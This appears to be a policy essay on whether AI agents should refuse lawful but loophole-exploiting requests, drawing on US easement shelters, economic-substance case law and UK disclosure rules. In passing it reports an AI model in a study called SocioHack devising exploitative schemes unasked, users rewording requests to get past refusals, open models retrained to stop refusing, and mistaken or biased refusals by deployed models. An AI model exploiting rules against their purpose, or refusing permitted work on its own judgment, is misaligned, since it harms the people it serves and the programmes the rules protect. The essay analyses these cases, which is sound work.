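In 2017 members of both parties introduced a bill to bar conservation easement deductions above 2.5 times the investment, and they reintroduced it eight times over the next four years. ProPublica found that the promoters' side had spent $11 million on lobbyists. The measure got into a large spending bill in 2021, but Senator Kyrsten Sinema, whose vote might have been needed to pass it, reportedly told the White House that she wanted the measure removed. Her reasons remain unclear. In May 2022 IRS Commissioner Charles Rettig conceded that enforcement had not slowed the deals and asked Congress to pass a law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Tax Deduction for Conservation Easement Contributions*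 (2022).

On 9 November 2022, the U.S. Tax Court set aside the IRS notice in *Green Valley Investors, LLC v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue* (2022) because the agency had skipped the public consultation that federal law requires for binding rules. Eleven of the court's 17 judges joined the opinion and two dissented, according to KPMG's *U.S. Tax Court* (2022). The ruling removed the penalties for failing to report but did not address whether the deductions were valid.

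The IRS proposed a replacement regulation on 8 December, 29 days after the ruling. On 29 December Congress used a retirement-savings law, SECURE 2.0, to disallow most of the deductions, with the same multiple of 2.5. The replacement regulation, *Syndicated Conservation Easement Transactions as Listed Transactions* (2024), became final on 8 October 2024. The statute that ended most of the deals therefore came six years after the notice, and a reporting rule that had been through public consultation came almost eight years after it. The loophole was open for longer than that, since EcoVest's deals began in 2013.

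### What sets the pace of each stage

Detection depends on how soon information reaches someone who can act on it. The disclosure forms that the IRS received in 2018 mostly concerned deals from 2017, and in September 2020 its figures still stopped at 2018. Staff had to count the investors by hand. AI could make this work much faster. Only 34 appraisers valued the land in all 296 deals of 2018, and the Justice Department says one man valued it in 51 of EcoVest's 58 deals. Software could quickly find patterns like these in the filings. But the IRS already knew about abusive easements in 2010, so faster detection would probably have saved little time here.

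The decision to act took years. An agency has limited staff and must choose which schemes to pursue and how. The IRS chose to attack easements with a 1980s rule that required donations to last forever, challenging deductions over details such as a landowner's right to move a damaged road. Several tax lawyers told Bloomberg Government that the agency should have written new rules instead. Some of them had represented the donors and have an interest in blaming the IRS, but Nancy McLaughlin, a law professor at the University of Utah, agrees. In March 2024 the Tax Court struck down the old rule too. The agency then had to argue about what the land was worth, and it started winning.

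Drafting was the quickest stage. The 2017 bill already contained the cap of 2.5 that Congress enacted five years later. The IRS published its proposal 29 days after it lost in the Tax Court, although it may have started earlier, because a federal appeals court had struck down a similar notice in March 2022 (Federal Tax Procedure Blog, 2024). AI can help with drafting, but in this case it could hardly have saved more than a few weeks.

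A statute needs votes, and this one took five years to get them. Lawmakers sometimes leave a loophole open on purpose, and better software does not help with that. Regulations have to go through a formal procedure, and the IRS took 22 months to turn its proposal into a final rule. It received only 26 comments and held one telephone hearing with five speakers, so most of the time presumably went to internal review and competing work. AI might shorten some of this.

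How long a loophole survives in court depends on the courts' schedules and on how long the other side can afford to fight. The promoters routinely set aside $500,000 or more per deal for audits and litigation. Court fights can also continue long after a scheme has ended. In November 2026 a federal appeals court ruled on a $78.5 million tax-shelter loss in a dispute that reached back to the 1999 tax year. Judge Matheson (2026) explains in *Blum v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue* that the IRS had found that the shelter lacked economic substance, and that the taxpayers lost at every stage. An anti-abuse doctrine defeated the scheme, but the litigation took decades.

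The second step of the speed argument holds in the easement case. It would probably have held even if the government had used AI throughout, because the slow stages depended on priorities, votes and judges. But six years is a poor estimate of the average closing time, because this shelter was unusually hard to shut down. ProPublica reports that audits and enforcement had been enough to end other tax schemes, while the easement promoters refused to back down.

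### How much the delay cost

Investors claimed $22 billion in deductions from 2016 to 2018 alone. At a 37 percent tax rate, those deductions would cut tax bills by about $8 billion if the IRS allowed them all. It has challenged most of them, and the IRS (2026) said in May that the Tax Court has on average allowed only 6 percent of the deduction claimed and has generally added a 40 percent penalty plus interest. The eventual loss for those years should therefore be well below $8 billion, though it depends on how much the IRS can collect.

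Congress's revenue estimators expected an early version of the measure, which covered deals made since December 2016, to raise $12.5 billion over about ten years. They estimated that a later version, which applied only to new deals, would have raised $7.7 billion. The bills and the periods differ somewhat, but the gap of nearly $5 billion is a rough estimate of the revenue Congress gave up by leaving out earlier deals.

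The delay also left a backlog. Over 1,100 easement cases were still open in May 2026, more than three years after the statute, about 740 of them in the Tax Court. Earlier settlement offers had resolved 405 cases, but taxpayers had accepted only 32 percent of the offers. The IRS tried another round of standard offers in May, then dropped it in August and set up a special office for easements instead (IRS, 2026).

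This is enough to support the third step, that large harm can occur while a loophole is open. It is weaker evidence for preferring the purposive agent, because a court-predicting agent would also have advised against nearly all of these deals.

### What a hundredfold increase would mean

A simple formula gives an idea of the scale of the problem that Schneier warns about. When loopholes appear and close at steady rates,

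open loopholes = loopholes discovered per year × average closing time in years.

This is Little's law from queueing theory, which also applies to customers in a shop. The numbers below are illustrative, because nobody seems to have measured either quantity for a whole legal system.

Suppose people discover ten loopholes a year and each stays open for five years, so 50 are open at any time. If AI raises discoveries to 1,000 a year and each loophole still takes five years to close, the number open climbs by 990 a year until it reaches 5,000. To keep the number at 50, the government would have to close each loophole in 50/1,000 of a year, or about 18 days. After losing its notice in court, the IRS took longer than that just to publish a proposal.

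This is the most alarming version of the speed argument, and its arithmetic is correct, but its assumptions are easier to question. One is that the supply of loopholes never runs out. If the law contains 2,000 usable gaps and patches add no more, a search that finds 1,000 a year will find them all in two years, and the number open can never reach 5,000. Another is that each loophole needs its own patch, but a single patch can close some variants before anyone tries them. For example, the 2024 easement regulation applies to listed deals and to anything "substantially similar", so it also covers promoters who switch from donating an easement to donating the land itself.

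Patches can also make things worse. Suppose that each patch opens r new gaps on average. Closing N loopholes takes N patches, which open rN new gaps. Closing those takes rN more patches, which open r²N gaps, and so on. The total number of patches is

N + rN + r²N + … = N/(1 − r), if r is below 1.

A stock of 50 loopholes takes about 63 patches if r is 0.2, 100 if it is 0.5 and 500 if it is 0.9. If r is 1 or more, the number of patches grows without limit.

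Nobody knows what r is for real laws, and the easement statute shows why it is hard to measure. The statute exempts family partnerships, historic buildings and land that the partnership has held for three years, and it does not cover gifts of the land itself. It also tests the partnership as a whole, so a deal can pass even if one investor receives more than 2.5 times what they paid. The IRS considered enough of these deals likely to be abusive that it kept them all under the reporting rule, which makes participants disclose a deal but does not disallow the deduction. Most of these gaps existed before the patch, which failed to close them, but they would still need more patches if promoters began using them.

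The value of new gaps also matters more than their number. In SocioHack, narrow patches kept letting new exploits through for 100 rounds, but the payoff fell. Suppose each patch opens r new gaps, each worth a share s of the gap it replaces, and every gap stays open for the same time. The total harm from a loophole and all its successors is then 1/(1 − rs) times the harm from the first, as long as rs is below 1. If each patch opens 1.5 gaps that are each worth half as much, patching never ends, but the total harm is only four times the original.

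### Searching first

Governments can run the same search as everyone else. If officials found and closed nine in ten of the loopholes in the illustration before anyone used them, 100 a year would be left, and the government could limit the number open at any one time to 50 while taking six months to close each one. This assumes that officials and taxpayers find the same loopholes, which is plausible if they use similar models, though taxpayers know more about their own affairs than officials do.

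But finding a loophole does not close it, and the IRS had known about abusive easements for 12 years before Congress acted. Officials still need the votes or the procedure to fix a flaw in an enacted law, and promoters could exploit a leaked list of unfixed flaws. Searching is far more useful while a law is still a bill, because drafters can then correct a gap by rewriting a sentence. Schneier's proposal to test new laws before enacting them would therefore do a good deal to prevent new loopholes but much less to close existing ones.

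The table shows how each change affects the closing time that would keep 50 loopholes open. All of the figures are illustrative.

| Assumption | New loopholes in use per year | Closing time needed |
|---|---|---|
| People search at today's rate | 10 | 5 years |
| AI finds 100 times as many | 1,000 | 18 days |
| The same, and each patch opens 0.5 new gaps | 2,000 | 9 days |
| The same as the second row, but officials close nine in ten first | 100 | 6 months |
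| The same as the second row, but people use only one in 100 | 10 | 5 years |

The last row matters because the formula measures closing time from when someone first uses a loophole. An unused loophole in a model's output harms nobody.

### Why people leave loopholes alone

Law professor Victor Fleischer's *Regulatory Arbitrage* (2010) examines the limits on this kind of planning, which exploits gaps between what a deal does economically and how the law treats it. Transaction costs are one limit, because people have to pay to set up an arrangement they would not otherwise choose and then live with it. Information costs are another, because investors, lenders and business partners have to understand an odd structure before they will trust it. There are also reputational costs, since a company that visibly games the rules may lose customers or attract regulators' attention.

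AI should lower information costs the most. It can explain a strange structure to a nervous investor, check the documents and answer questions at any hour. The average easement deal in 2018 had about 110 investors, and EcoVest found its clients through brokers, financial advisers and accountants who took referral fees. An AI agent that recruited investors directly could replace many of these intermediaries. It could also lower the transaction costs that come from paperwork.

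Other transaction costs would remain. The promoter still has to buy the land and set money aside for a court fight, although AI might make the fight cheaper. An appraiser has to sign the valuation. A charity also has to accept the gift, and the Land Trust Alliance, a trade association, barred its 950 members from taking easements from syndicated deals. The easement promoters made enough profit to cover these costs, but the costs would stop many smaller schemes.

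AI does little to reduce the reputational risk of exploiting loopholes for people who depend on their good name. EcoVest's usual appraiser gave up all his licences after several complaints to state boards. Another large promoter, Ornstein-Schuler, left the business in 2019. But an AI adviser might weaken this restraint, because it has no licence to lose and a client can consult it without a human professional hearing of the plan.

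Lower costs also let more people use known loopholes. If a scheme costs $50,000 to set up, it makes sense only for someone who stands to gain more than that. If AI cuts the cost to $5,000, many more people can profit from it. The formula for open loopholes leaves this out because it includes the number of loopholes but not how many people use each one. The easement shelter grew in the same way. The IRS counted about 12,000 different investors in 2016 and 16,900 in 2018, while the basic scheme stayed the same.

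The new users would often be small, with less reputation to protect. If a national supermarket chain split itself into companies of 45 staff to collect grants meant for small firms, newspapers would report it. The owner of a firm with 90 staff could probably do the same without anyone outside the grant office noticing.

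## Does the speed gap justify refusing lawful requests?

The fourth step of the speed argument is that agents that refuse to exploit loopholes would prevent the harm loopholes cause, and the fifth is that rule-of-law concerns should therefore give way. Much of the appeal of both steps comes from assuming that an agent must either obey only the words of a law or enforce its purpose. An agent that follows its prediction of how courts would rule does neither, and how much harm it would prevent depends on how courts treat schemes that satisfy a law's words but not its purpose.

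### How courts treat schemes that follow the words

American courts have had a way to deal with legal loopholes since 1935. Evelyn Gregory owned a company that held valuable shares in another firm, and she wanted to sell them without first paying the tax on a dividend. Tax law let companies reorganise tax-free, so she set up a new company, moved the shares into it, dissolved it six days after creating it and took the shares herself. Each step matched the statute's definition of a reorganisation. In *Gregory v. Helvering*, the Supreme Court agreed that people may lawfully arrange their affairs to reduce their taxes, but held that this was not the kind of reorganisation the statute was meant to cover, because the new company had never done any business and nobody meant it to.

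Lower courts developed the ruling into the economic substance doctrine, and in 2010 Congress wrote it into the tax code as section 7701(o). Where the doctrine is relevant, a transaction has economic substance only if it passes both parts of a test:

1. It changes the taxpayer's economic position in a meaningful way, apart from the effect on federal income tax.
2. The taxpayer has a substantial purpose for it, apart from that effect.

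A transaction that fails either part earns no tax benefit, even if it satisfies every specific rule.

In *Liberty Global, Inc. v. United States of America* (2026), the Tenth Circuit, the federal appeals court in Denver, applied the doctrine to a new loophole. The tax reform of 2017 taxed American companies each year on certain profits of their foreign subsidiaries. It also let them deduct dividends from foreign profits, a deduction Congress meant only for profits exempt from the annual tax. But a company owed the annual tax only if it still owned the subsidiary on the last day of the tax year. A company that sold a subsidiary a few days earlier could avoid the tax on the subsidiary's profits and still use those profits to claim the deduction.

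Liberty Global, a telecommunications company, began exploring this gap in June 2018 and went through 16 versions of its plan, Project Soy. Over four days that December, three internal changes to a Belgian subsidiary created $4.8 billion in earnings on paper. The group then sold its stake in the subsidiary to its own British parent at a $2.4 billion gain, and the paper earnings let it treat the whole gain as a deductible dividend.

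In 2019, the Treasury tried to close the gap with a regulation retroactive to the start of 2018. A district court struck the regulation down because the Treasury had skipped public consultation, but the scheme failed anyway. The company admitted that the first three steps had not meaningfully changed its economic position and had no substantial purpose besides tax. It argued only that the doctrine was irrelevant to a plan that complied with the code, and two of the three appeal judges disagreed.

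The ruling came more than seven years after the transactions, but the government held the money in the meantime because the company had paid the tax with its original return and then sued for a refund of nearly $110 million. If Liberty Global had asked a court-predicting agent to carry out Project Soy in 2018, the agent could have estimated the scheme's chances in court within minutes, using cases that go back to 1935. An agent can act on such a forecast the day a client proposes a scheme. This is a better answer to the speed gap than patching loopholes faster, at least where an anti-abuse doctrine already exists.

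Sanctions law gets a similar result by writing a ban on evasion into the rules. American sanctions generally prohibit dealings with listed people and with companies in which they own at least 50 percent. Most sanctions orders also prohibit any transaction meant to evade them. For example, if a trader pays a company so that it can pass the money to a sanctioned businessman who owns 49 percent of it, the ban on evasion covers the payment even though the ownership rule does not cover the company. Another federal law targets the cash version of the firm-splitting trick by making it a crime to split deposits to avoid the report that banks must file on cash transactions above $10,000. Even an agent that reads the law literally would have to refuse these requests, because the text itself prohibits transactions with these purposes.

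### How far the doctrine reaches

Predicting how courts will rule is harder when judges disagree about the doctrine, as they do now. In her dissent in Liberty Global's case, Judge Allison Eid argued that the doctrine applies only where a tax provision turns on economic reality, through a word such as "reorganization", "loss" or "indebtedness", and not where Congress let taxpayers choose the form freely, such as how to classify a business. She thought that by looking to the purpose of the statute, the majority had given the government "a blank check". The majority replied, in effect, that if harmless steps could protect a scheme, tax lawyers would quickly learn to include some.

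The Tax Court takes a position closer to Eid's. In *Patel v. Commissioner* (November 2025), it held that a judge must decide whether the doctrine is relevant before applying the two-part test. The law firm Crowell & Moring contrasts the two rulings in *Documenting Business Purpose After IRS 10th Circ. Win*. In August 2026, in an order also titled *Liberty Global, Inc. v. United States* (2026), the Tenth Circuit declined to rehear the case, although three of its twelve active judges wanted to. Another law firm, Davis Polk, criticizes the original decision for giving little useful guidance in *Divided 10th Circuit Affirms District Court Economic Substance Doctrine*.

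The doctrine also faces a rule-of-law objection. The American Forest & Paper Association supported Liberty Global's request for a rehearing. According to Conventus Law's summary, it argued that taxpayers who rely in good faith on the code's words cannot foresee how judges will recharacterise their deals, yet face penalties regardless of fault. The objection has some force, but Liberty Global was a poor example of a surprised taxpayer. Its executives had followed the Treasury's plans, and their advisers had warned them that a retroactive regulation might arrive by the end of June 2019.

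Anti-abuse doctrines give up some predictability to prevent abuse, but Congress enacted this one, judges publicly explain how they apply it, and taxpayers can appeal. A purposive agent would give up at least as much predictability without any of those safeguards.

The doctrine probably covers the best-known loophole that an AI system has found, o1-preview's scheme with a common trust fund and two opposite bets. The paper that published the scheme, extracted on TaxProf Blog, concludes that it poses little danger to the Treasury because it is "probably a loser in court", and adds that participants would probably have to report it to the IRS. It would presumably lose because the two bets cancel out and the taxpayer claims a large loss without having lost much. "Loss" is also one of the words that trigger the doctrine on Eid's narrower view, so the scheme would probably fail under either approach.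 A court-predicting agent would warn the client and decline to set it up.

This depends on the agent forecasting accurately. The 2025 models were poor at judging which tax schemes would hold up, and the same weakness would hurt a purposive agent, which has to understand a scheme before it can identify the purpose the scheme defeats.

### A scheme that the courts upheld

Only schemes that courts would allow can show the need for a purposive agent. A good example is the plan in *Summa Holdings v. Comm'r of Internal Revenue*, which Judge Sutton (2017) considered in an opinion for the federal appeals court in Cincinnati.

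Advisers to the Benenson family, which controlled a group of manufacturers called Summa Holdings, combined two tax breaks. The first was a domestic international sales corporation, or DISC, a shell company through which exporters can lower the tax on their export income. The second was the Roth IRA, a retirement account in which investments grow tax-free. In 2008 the standard limit on Roth contributions was $5,000 a year, and single people earning over $116,000 could contribute nothing.

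In 2001 the family's two sons each put $3,500 into a Roth account, and each account paid $1,500 for shares in a new DISC. Summa Holdings paid commissions to the DISC, which paid them out as dividends that went into the accounts after a 33 percent tax. The family moved about $5.2 million out of the company this way between 2002 and 2008, and by 2008 each account held more than $3 million. Both sons earned over $500,000 that year, so neither could have contributed to a Roth account directly.

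The IRS accepted that every step complied with the code, but reclassified the payments as contributions that exceeded the limit. The court ruled for the family. Judge Sutton's opinion opened with the emperor Caligula, who posted his tax laws in tiny print and high up so that nobody could read them. Sutton asked what the point of publishing the law is if officials can undo transactions that it expressly authorises. Congress had designed DISCs to be "all form and no substance", so there was no economic reality for the IRS to restore.

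He also borrowed a comparison from the law professor Joseph Isenbergh. A person who calls a dog a cow to claim a cow subsidy does not qualify under the statute, but a rich person who buys real cows to get the subsidy does, even if that annoys the subsidy's supporters. On this view, Evelyn Gregory's transaction was like the mislabeled dog, while the Benensons' was like the real cows. Sutton wrote that if the IRS was right that Congress never intended the combination, Congress should fix it. Two other federal appeals courts ruled for the family in related cases in 2018.

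The court that allowed the Benensons' plan thought it used both tax breaks to reduce tax, as Congress intended, and undercut only the contribution limits. An agent following the law's purpose would have had to decide which purpose counted. The IRS argued that Congress meant Roth accounts for people on low and middle incomes, but had no data to support this when the judges pressed it. Since then, Congress had also voted to let people of any income move money from traditional retirement accounts into Roth accounts. An agent that refused to help the Benensons might have been defending a policy that Congress was already abandoning.

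Sutton's opinion also exposes a bias in this kind of enforcement. As far as the court knew, the IRS had never reclassified a transaction to reduce somebody's tax. Purposive refusal has the same bias, because users would lose whenever a rule's text and purpose diverged. An agent can refuse to help a firm that meets the words of the grant rules but not their aim, yet it cannot get the grant for a struggling firm with 51 staff, which the aim would plausibly include.

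The table compares the two agents on the schemes discussed so far, as if a client asked for each one today.

| Scheme | Satisfies the specific rules? | Court-predicting agent | Purposive agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gregory's six-day company | Yes | Declines | Refuses |
| Project Soy | Yes | Probably declines | Refuses |
| The AI-generated tax strategy | Perhaps | Probably declines | Refuses |
| Payment through a company that a sanctioned man owns 49 percent of | Yes | Declines | Refuses |
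| DISC shares in a Roth account | Yes | Helps | Depends on which purpose it picks |
| Splitting the firm of 90 staff | Yes | Depends on past rulings | Refuses |

The agents differ only in the last two rows. Nobody seems to have measured what share of all loopholes courts would uphold. That share is probably higher outside tax, because many regulations have no general anti-abuse doctrine behind them, and the grant rules have no ban on evasion.

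### The best case for refusing

Some schemes that courts would uphold do harm that closing the loophole later can't undo. Tax schemes usually don't, because governments can collect the money afterwards, though slowly. In the case over the 1999 tax shelter, Matheson and his colleagues upheld a decision that left the taxpayers facing about $22 million in taxes and penalties. Law360's *Tax Court Nixes Trader's $170M Dividend Tax Break* reports a similar ruling against a trading firm, whose 2012 deductions failed an anti-abuse rule.

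Other harms are permanent. Suppose a law requires a permit to drain any wetland larger than ten hectares. A developer with 60 hectares asks an agent to divide the land among seven companies he controls and drain each plot separately. If the courts read the size limit literally, a court-predicting agent would help. The legislature might close the loophole a year later, but that would not restore the wetland.

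The second worry is that one model serves many people. An accountant who spots a gap can tell a few dozen clients, and rivals may take months to notice it. A model can suggest the same plan to everyone who asks a similar question that week. If the grant programme for small firms had $100 million and paid $20,000 per grant, it could fund 5,000 grants. If a million firms used the same agent and 2,500 of them split in two, their applications would use up the fund, perhaps before anyone in the grant office noticed a pattern. Firms that really are small would get nothing. The time it took to close the loophole would hardly matter, since nearly all the harm would happen in the first weeks.

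The same concentration makes refusal easy to arrange. A developer can change how one model responds to all its users, whereas nobody could persuade thousands of accountants to leave a gap alone. So there is a reasonable case for refusing some lawful requests, when the harm is serious and either permanent or too sudden for anyone to respond. But the speed argument would make refusal easier to justify for loopholes in general, and most of them cost somebody a recoverable sum of money.

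### Mistakes spread at the same speed

A wrong refusal by a widely used model also affects all its users at once. An accountant who misjudges what a grant is for costs a few clients some money, and those clients can get a second opinion. If an agent used by a million firms makes the same mistake, all of them get the same wrong answer. *Law-Following AI*, by O'Keefe and colleagues, gives an example from outside law of what can happen when a developer's values override lawful requests. In early 2024, Google's Gemini image generator refused to draw a white couple while drawing couples of other races. According to the paper, the incident led to widespread concern that AI products reflected the politics of the companies' staff.

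The errors may also be hard to see. In the proceedings of the Cambridge workshop, O'Keefe and colleagues describe an agent that learns during training, without being told to, to treat a trait such as sex as a sign of likely lawbreaking. It might then refuse a man something it would do for a woman. An agent that looks for abusive intent in lawful requests would have even more room for this kind of error, because it would have no clear legal line to check its judgments against.

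Defenders of refusal can answer that a developer can correct a model in days, much faster than a legislature can amend a statute, and that a literal model's failures are just as uniform because it helps everyone with the same bad scheme. Both points are right, but developers can only correct mistakes that someone notices, and mistaken refusals are harder to notice. When an agent files a dubious application, the grant office can reject it and the owner can sue, which leaves a record and perhaps a ruling. A wrong refusal usually leaves neither. The Benensons won because their advisers went ahead with a plan that the IRS disliked. If everyone's agent had refused in 2001, no court would have decided whether the plan was lawful.

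*Law-Following AI* notes that if one judge's ruling could change how every law-following agent reads the law, that judge's errors would affect everyone. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest sending disputes about the law governing such agents first to a panel of judges chosen at random from around the country. Whoever designs a purposive agent's theory of what laws are for would have comparable influence, but no panel would review their work.

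### Users can switch

Refusal prevents harm only if the user then gives up. If a is the share of would-be exploiters whose agent refuses and s is the share of those who find another way, then

share of harm prevented = a × (1 − s),

assuming that everyone's scheme does equal damage. If half of them use agents that refuse and 80 percent of those find a substitute, refusal prevents 10 percent of the harm. If 95 percent use such agents and only 20 percent find a substitute, it prevents 76 percent.

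Users can currently find substitutes for an agent that refuses easily. Several capable models are open, so anyone can download one and retrain it to stop refusing. Some users won't need to switch, because rewording a request can be enough to avoid a refusal, as it was in SocioHack.

The people with the most to gain are also the most likely to keep trying after a refusal. A promoter with millions of dollars at stake will try several models, while the owner of a bakery with 60 staff may accept the first refusal. The formula therefore overstates the benefit of refusal, because the largest schemes are the most likely to survive. But cheap advice would bring in small users for the first time, and a small obstacle could deter many of them. Refusal could help keep large numbers of small users from draining a grant fund, even if it did nothing to stop a professional tax shelter.

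Near-universal adoption would fix most of this, but it would also greatly strengthen the rule-of-law objection, because the owner of the 90-person firm could no longer go elsewhere. So as purposive refusal prevents more harm, it works more like a law and needs more of a law's authority.

A legislature could supply that authority by requiring all agents to refuse, but it could instead pass a general anti-abuse rule for the field, as Britain did for tax in 2013. That rule would bind accountants as well as software and let the owner argue the case in court. Agents that predict court rulings would then refuse abusive schemes because they were unlawful, and would still stop them before an auditor had to find them.

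### Some delay is deliberate

Legislatures and agencies are slow partly by design. Bills go through committees and two chambers, and agencies must consult the public, so that people a rule would hurt can object before it binds them. Courts enforce the consultation requirement, and struck down both the IRS notice on easements and the Treasury's regulation on foreign dividends because officials had skipped it.

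An agent that refuses to use a loophole because it is sure the legislature will close it takes a side in a debate the legislature has not settled. The bill to cap easement deductions at 2.5 times the investment was before Congress for five years. An agent that refused every deal above that multiple in 2018 would have been enforcing a bill that Congress had not passed.

The easement case is also a problem for this objection. Lobbying and one senator's resistance seem to have held up a bill that members of both parties backed, and it is hard to call that careful deliberation. The people who designed these procedures also didn't have to consider how they would cope with a thousand new loopholes a year. So some of the delay deserves no respect, but an agent usually can't tell which part. A gap that looks like an oversight may have been left in to win somebody's vote, and the public record may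 not mention the bargain. Courts have the same difficulty, which was one reason Sutton preferred to apply the tax code's text and leave the repairs to Congress.

### Is the speed gap an emergency?

The fifth step resembles an argument for emergency powers, that ordinary procedure must give way when a danger moves too fast for it. Legal systems accept this reasoning with conditions, usually necessity, proportionality, a time limit and review by somebody else. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights lets a state suspend some of its obligations during a public emergency that threatens the life of the nation, but only as far as the situation strictly requires. In the United States, a president's declaration under the National Emergencies Act of 1976 lapses after a year unless the president renews it.

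Purposive refusal does badly on necessity, proportionality and court review. It is necessary only if milder measures would fail, and court-predicting agents would already stop many of the worst schemes. A developer that saw thousands of firms asking how to split themselves could also alert the grant office without refusing anyone. Proportionality requires the response to match the danger, but a general refusal policy applies to a $20,000 grant as well as to a wetland. Courts also do not review an agent's refusals.

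The time limit is the hardest condition to meet. Emergency powers make sense when people expect normal conditions to return, but nobody expects AI to get slower. An exception that lasts as long as AI outpaces legislatures would last indefinitely. Governments also tend to extend real time limits. US presidents, for example, have renewed the national emergency over Iran every year since 1979.

A fair objection to this comparison is that emergency rules restrain governments, which can imprison people, while a software company that declines some work is using an ordinary freedom. Lawyers and accountants turn away distasteful clients without having to show that it is necessary. The objection is persuasive for a single company with plenty of competitors, but the speed argument works only if companies adopt the policy together. Anyone who defends refusal as a private choice has to accept that users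 can easily take the same request to a competitor.

A permanent change in circumstances can still justify a permanent change in the rules. When cars replaced horses, legislatures wrote traffic codes. The speed gap is a good reason for legislatures to add anti-abuse rules, adopt faster procedures or both, but a much weaker reason for agents to act as if legislatures had already done so.

### Looking for loopholes unasked

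The objections so far concern an agent that refuses a client's request for a scheme. They are much weaker against an agent that doesn't look for loopholes on its own. In the workshop proceedings, O'Keefe and colleagues define law-following AI as refusing both illegal orders and illegal means of carrying out lawful orders. This distinction between orders and means is also useful for loopholes. The owner of the 90-person firm might order an agent to split the firm and apply twice, or the agent might choose the split itself after he tells it to get the firm whatever grants it can.

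An agent that won't split the company unless the owner asks takes away nothing the law allows him, since he can still ask. It also protects an owner who only wanted help with some forms. He may be unpleasantly surprised to find that he now runs two companies, and he would have to repay the money if a court treated them as one. In a tax case, he might also owe a penalty that applies regardless of fault.

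This restraint would deal with much of the danger from mass use. Most of the 2,500 owners in the grant example would never have thought of splitting their firms. An agent that pursues outcomes without restraint, like the model in SocioHack, could spread a scheme among people who never wanted one.

The restraint needs limits too. A tax adviser who notices that a client qualifies for an ordinary relief and keeps quiet has done a bad job. Sutton suggested that a company's managers may have a duty to choose the cheaper of two legal forms. An agent should therefore claim reliefs that the law plainly offers. If the owner asks whether there is any lawful way for a firm of his size to get the grant, the agent should tell him about the split and its risks, because hiding the answer would amount to a refusal he could not see. The boundary between an ordinary relief and a loophole will often be unclear,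 but mistakes about it do less harm than mistaken refusals, since the user can correct them with a question.

Training an agent to behave this way may be difficult, since the model in SocioHack failed to recognise most of its own exploitative plans. Developers could add a safeguard that does not depend on recognising loopholes by requiring an agent to get explicit approval before it creates a company, moves contracts or changes who owns something. The owner would then see the plan in plain words before 45 of his staff changed employer. This safeguard is only partial, because a promoter who asked for the scheme by name would approve it.

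## Closing loopholes by targeted legislation

On 5 March 2012, British tax officials learned of a scheme that put a property business through a series of transactions to create an artificial loss, which wealthy people could set against their other income. Eight days later, a minister announced that the law would change. Parliament later passed the change and backdated it to the day of the announcement. *Tax avoidance* (2012), a report by the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog, cites the case as an example of prompt action.

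The case also supports a counter-reply to the speed argument, which is that agents should keep obeying the law as courts apply it, and legislatures should close important loopholes quickly enough that agents don't need to guess at a law's purpose. The six-year fight over easements shows that legislatures don't reliably do this. To do better, they would need to learn of schemes early, write amendments that cover more than one scheme, test drafts before passing them, and choose start dates that leave no time for a rush to use the loophole.

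### Making people report schemes

American and British tax law both make people report certain schemes. *Shelter Check* (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2022) explains the American system of "reportable transactions". The IRS can list a scheme, as it did with the easement deals, and anyone who uses it must then report it or face penalties. Other categories depend on how an adviser sells a plan. A client must report a deal if the adviser asked for secrecy, or promised to refund part of the fee if the IRS successfully challenged it.

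Britain's system, Disclosure of Tax Avoidance Schemes (DOTAS), dates from 2004. It requires promoters to report an arrangement if a tax advantage is one of its main benefits and it has a "hallmark", such as secrecy or a premium fee. They must do so within five days of first marketing the scheme, according to *Disclosure of Disguised Remuneration schemes*, published by the tax authority, HMRC. HMRC then gives the scheme a number, which its users must put on their tax returns. Before 2004, officials mostly learned of schemes from tax returns, many months after the tax year had ended.

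By March 2012, promoters had disclosed 2,289 schemes, not counting those for value-added tax. *The Disclosure of Tax Avoidance Schemes Regime* (Devereux, Freedman and Vella, 2012) gives figures for how many schemes were disclosed and how many led to a change in the law. The two sets of figures cover slightly different years.

| Year | Schemes disclosed (April to March) | Disclosed schemes that led to a change in the law (June to May) |
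|---|---|---|
| 2005–06 | 607 | 224 |
| 2006–07 | 346 | 177 |
| 2007–08 | 277 | 104 |
| 2008–09 | 130 | 40 |
| 2009–10 | 177 | 15 |
| 2010–11 | 118 | 9 |

Disclosures may have fallen because cautious advisers reported too much at first, or because promoters gave up or found ways around the disclosure rules, which the government has had to rewrite repeatedly. HMRC says the number of law changes fell because it was challenging more schemes under existing law, as the schemes plainly did not work.

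An agent that predicts court rulings would already decline schemes that plainly fail. Only the rest need targeted legislation, and in 2010–11 they made up roughly one in thirteen disclosed schemes. The true share of schemes that worked may have been higher, since HMRC could have ignored small ones.

The figures also show roughly how much legislation Parliament would need if AI found many more schemes. Between 2005 and 2011, Parliament changed the law in response to 569 disclosed schemes. HMRC counted 60 measures informed by disclosure over a slightly longer period, so each measure dealt with at least nine schemes on average. At that rate, the 1,000 new loopholes a year in the earlier illustration would need up to 105 measures a year, compared with the seven or eight that Parliament passed.

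HMRC estimated in 2012 that the disclosure rules captured 46 percent of the tax at risk from avoidance, though much of the rest lay outside their scope. In the rules' first eight years, HMRC obtained only eleven penalties against promoters who failed to disclose, each for £5,000. Promoters could usually produce a lawyer's opinion that they had no duty to report. About 36,000 people were still using avoidance schemes in 2022–23, according to *HMRC turns the screw on tax scheme promoters* (2025), from the accountancy body ICAEW. HMRC's *Closing in on promoters of marketed tax avoidance schemes* (2025) sets out government plans to let officials issue penalties for failing to disclose without going to a tribunal, and to ban the promotion of schemes with no realistic prospect of success.

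AI advice fits these rules badly because they assume there is a promoter. One hallmark is that a promoter could charge a premium fee for the idea, but nobody could charge much for an idea that a chatbot gives to any subscriber. According to HMRC's *Tax avoidance disclosure statistics* (2006), users who devise their own scheme must disclose it themselves. Someone who got a scheme from a chatbot would probably count as having devised it, but would probably not know about the duty.

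Blair-Stanek and colleagues proposed making strategies that taxpayers or their advisers find with AI reportable, unless the AI tool was available to the general public. They wanted to spare lawyers who use ordinary research software, and they feared that a big accounting firm would secretly build a better tool than anyone else had. But their team later published a new strategy that came from o1-preview, which anyone could subscribe to, so this rule would not have covered it. If the exemption were dropped, the IRS would receive reports of ordinary tax planning, because so many advisers now use AI.

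Too many reports can be as useless as too few. Devereux and colleagues cite New York State, which received over 28,000 disclosure statements for two tax years. It would make more sense to base the duty to report on features of the scheme itself, such as a large loss on paper with little real loss behind it, and to use AI to sort the reports. Legislatures could also require AI developers to report any surge in requests for the same unusual structure.

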